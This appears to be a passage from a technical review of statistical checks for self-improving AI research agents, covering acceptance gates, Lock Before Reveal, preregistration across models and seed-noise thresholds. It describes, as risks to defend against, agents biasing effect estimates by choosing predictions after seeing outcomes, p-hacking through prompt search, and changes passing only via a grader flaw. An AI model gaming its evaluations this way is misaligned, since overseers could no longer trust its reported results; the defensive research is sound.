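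A looser gate can be reasonable if researchers later test the changes on separate tasks. In Yang and Xu's *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), an agent that controls a simulated robot arm rewrites the rules and facts in its own harness. The system keeps a rewrite if the new version passes at least three more validation episodes than the current one and is no less safe. Yang and Xu then tested the final versions on 99 episodes of task types that the loop had never used. Versions from five improvement runs passed 18 to 42 more episodes than the original. The winner's curse can't explain these gains, because the loop did not use those episodes to select versions.

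The validation step did not catch every danger. All seven collisions with the table in the held-out tests came from improved versions. Yang and Xu traced the collisions to a part of the gripper that the robot's tools don't report, and they recommend enforcing the clearance in the code that moves the arm.

### Fixing the analysis before seeing the outcomes

PACE needs two versions that the harness can score on the same questions. An agent that analyses a randomised experiment has a different problem, because it may use the same outcomes both to improve its analysis and to estimate the effect. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (November 2026) proposes a rule called Lock Before Reveal for this case.

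The agent's task is to write programs that predict each participant's outcome from earlier records, such as a customer's past purchases. Good predictions remove some of the variation between people, which makes the estimate of the effect more precise. Suppose a new web page has no effect on spending, each customer has an even chance of seeing it, and a program predicts that one customer will spend $10 either way. The customer spends $12. The method doubles the $2 error and counts it as +$4 if the customer saw the new page and −$4 if not. These average to zero, the true effect. If the program had made a worse prediction of $8, the method would count +$8 or −$8, which also average to zero but add more noise.

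The positive and negative amounts no longer cancel if the agent chooses the prediction after learning which page the customer saw. Suppose it picks whichever prediction makes the effect look larger. If the customer saw the new page, it predicts $8, which adds $8 to the estimate. If not, it predicts $10, which subtracts $4. The average is now +$2, although the page does nothing.

Lock Before Reveal prevents this by dividing the participants into batches. The harness fixes the program for each batch before revealing that batch's assignments and outcomes. It then calculates the scores and adds them permanently to the estimate. The agent can use what it has learned to improve the program for the next batch, but it can't change the analysis of an earlier one. The estimate stays unbiased even if the agent sees the estimated effect after every round and searches for a significant result.

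To measure false positives, the researchers had eleven models analyse 240 experiments each, all with a true effect of zero.

| Procedure | Experiments with a significant result |
|---|---|
| Up to ten rounds of search on the full data | 11.1% |
| Lock Before Reveal | 6.8% |
| The model's first analysis, with no search | 7.5% |
| Expected rate | 5% |

Repeated search therefore added 3.6 percentage points to the rate of the first analysis, and locking removed the increase. The researchers also reanalysed the full data with the programs proposed under the locked procedure and reported the most significant result. The rate for individual models then rose back to 8.8–12.1%, so the benefit came from the timing and not from better programs.

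The locked procedure's 6.8% is above 5%, but search can't explain that, because the first analysis had a similar rate. The models probably all used the same 240 random assignments. With that many, a 5% rate has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the 7.5% could be chance variation that affected all the models. In a check with 2,000 new assignments, the locked intervals missed the true effect 5.0 to 5.1% of the time, close to the expected 5%.

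The procedure also uses all the data for the estimate, whereas a common alternative reserves some for the search. If three of ten batches go to the search, the remaining seven give an interval about 20% wider than all ten would. In the experiments, better predictions recovered most of this loss, but the intervals were still 3.5% wider than with no adjustment. Lock Before Reveal made them 15% narrower on average, which has the same effect as adding about 40% more participants.

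These benefits require known assignment probabilities, outcomes that can arrive in batches, some earlier randomised data to fit the first predictions, and an effect of interest fixed in advance. Locking would not help an agent that searches ordinary survey data for any interesting relationship. It also does not allow an agent to stop the experiment as soon as the result becomes significant, because the guarantee only covers a stopping point chosen beforehand.

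Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a related method for studies that use a language model to label data, where researchers can try different prompts until they get the result they want. The researcher registers the full procedure and then runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards. In two tasks with no true effect, 73.9% and 72.7% of the settings that produced a false result on one model failed to do so on the next. In a preregistered test, six of seven such settings failed to reproduce the false result.

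About a quarter of the false results survived the change of model, so this protection is much weaker than a 5% limit. Models can share a bias towards the same label, which switching models won't remove.

### Measuring the noise before crediting a gain

Research agents that train other models face noise from the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* by Jain and Linares (2026), an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 tunes the training of small networks that steer a simulated spacecraft. The agent can search freely, but the system credits an improvement only after it passes a separate three-part check.

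First, the system trains a fixed baseline with ten seeds to measure the noise. On a task where the spacecraft had to reach a target, the baseline missed by 4.04 metres on average, with a standard deviation σ of 0.26 metres. Next, the system retrains the agent's best few configurations with fresh seeds and counts a gain only if the new average beats the baseline by at least 2σ. The agent's best configuration missed by 0.101 metres on average, an improvement of about 15σ. Finally, the system reverses the agent's edits one at a time to find which ones mattered.

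The fresh seeds changed the winner on both of the tasks that Jain and Linares tried. On the second task, docking without entering a forbidden zone, the network with the best single run scored 0.33 in that run (lower is better) but averaged 0.61 over ten new seeds. A wider network averaged 0.38 and was far more consistent. With only a few seeds, the agent's change to the learning rate had also seemed important for docking, but it no longer did once the researchers measured the noise over ten.

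The 2σ threshold is strict. If both configurations vary equally and the system trains each with ten seeds, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 0.45σ. A useless change would pass less than once in a thousand times, but a real gain of 1σ would also fail nearly every time. The gains here were so large that almost any reasonable test would have accepted them, so the experiments are weak evidence of how the check handles difficult cases.

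Judging improvements against the baseline's noise can also reject real ones. On the first task, the winning configuration varied by only 0.007 metres between seeds, compared with 0.26 for the baseline. Once the agent had reduced the error to 0.2 metres, no later improvement could exceed even 1σ of the baseline's noise, although halving the error would have been easy to confirm against the winning configuration's noise. Measuring the noise again after each major improvement would fix this but would require more training runs.

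*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of research agents that repeats an experiment with a second seed before accepting an improvement within the measured range of noise. This check needs fewer runs because it doesn't repeat experiments with larger gains, but it gives less protection. If a useless change has an even chance of beating the current score on each run, it will do so twice in a row 25% of the time.

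### Cost, assumptions and missed effects

The methods suit different kinds of feedback, so a developer can't simply choose the one with the lowest false positive rate.

| Method | Extra cost | Main assumption | Real effects it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training an agent in statistics | Thousands of simulated tasks, once | The reference analyses are right | Unknown, because the scores combine both kinds of error |
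| PACE | None in its tests, which used 18% fewer evaluations | A useless change wins no more often than it loses | Small gains, especially with few questions |
| Lock Before Reveal | Batches and some earlier randomised data | Random assignment with known probabilities | Effects too small for the final interval |
| Seed-noise threshold | About ten runs for the baseline and ten for each finalist | The baseline's noise also applies to later versions | Gains below 2σ |

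Whether the methods in the table are practical depends on how long each result takes to produce. PACE's 475 questions would take about eight minutes at one second each, but 475 hours of agent time if each were a software task that took an agent an hour. A developer who can't collect enough results to detect a plausible gain may do better to leave the current version alone, or to judge the change by reading it.

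An acceptance test would also accept a change that scores higher only because of a flaw in the grader, such as the spreadsheet shortcut that Zeng and colleagues found. Rejecting a change doesn't correct the model's belief that it worked. If the model writes that belief into its memory, the mistake can return in a later run unless the harness also tests the lessons saved there.

Missed gains can add up over a long run. Twenty edits worth one point each would together raise the score by 20 points, but a test that reliably detects only five-point gains would reject nearly all of them. A harness could test the edits as a bundle, because their combined gain is easier to detect. It would then also accept useless or harmful edits, which are difficult to remove afterwards. On the first spacecraft task, reversing any one of four edits made no clear difference, but reversing all four together nearly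 doubled the error. An agent may need as many runs to find out which edits matter as it saved by testing them together.
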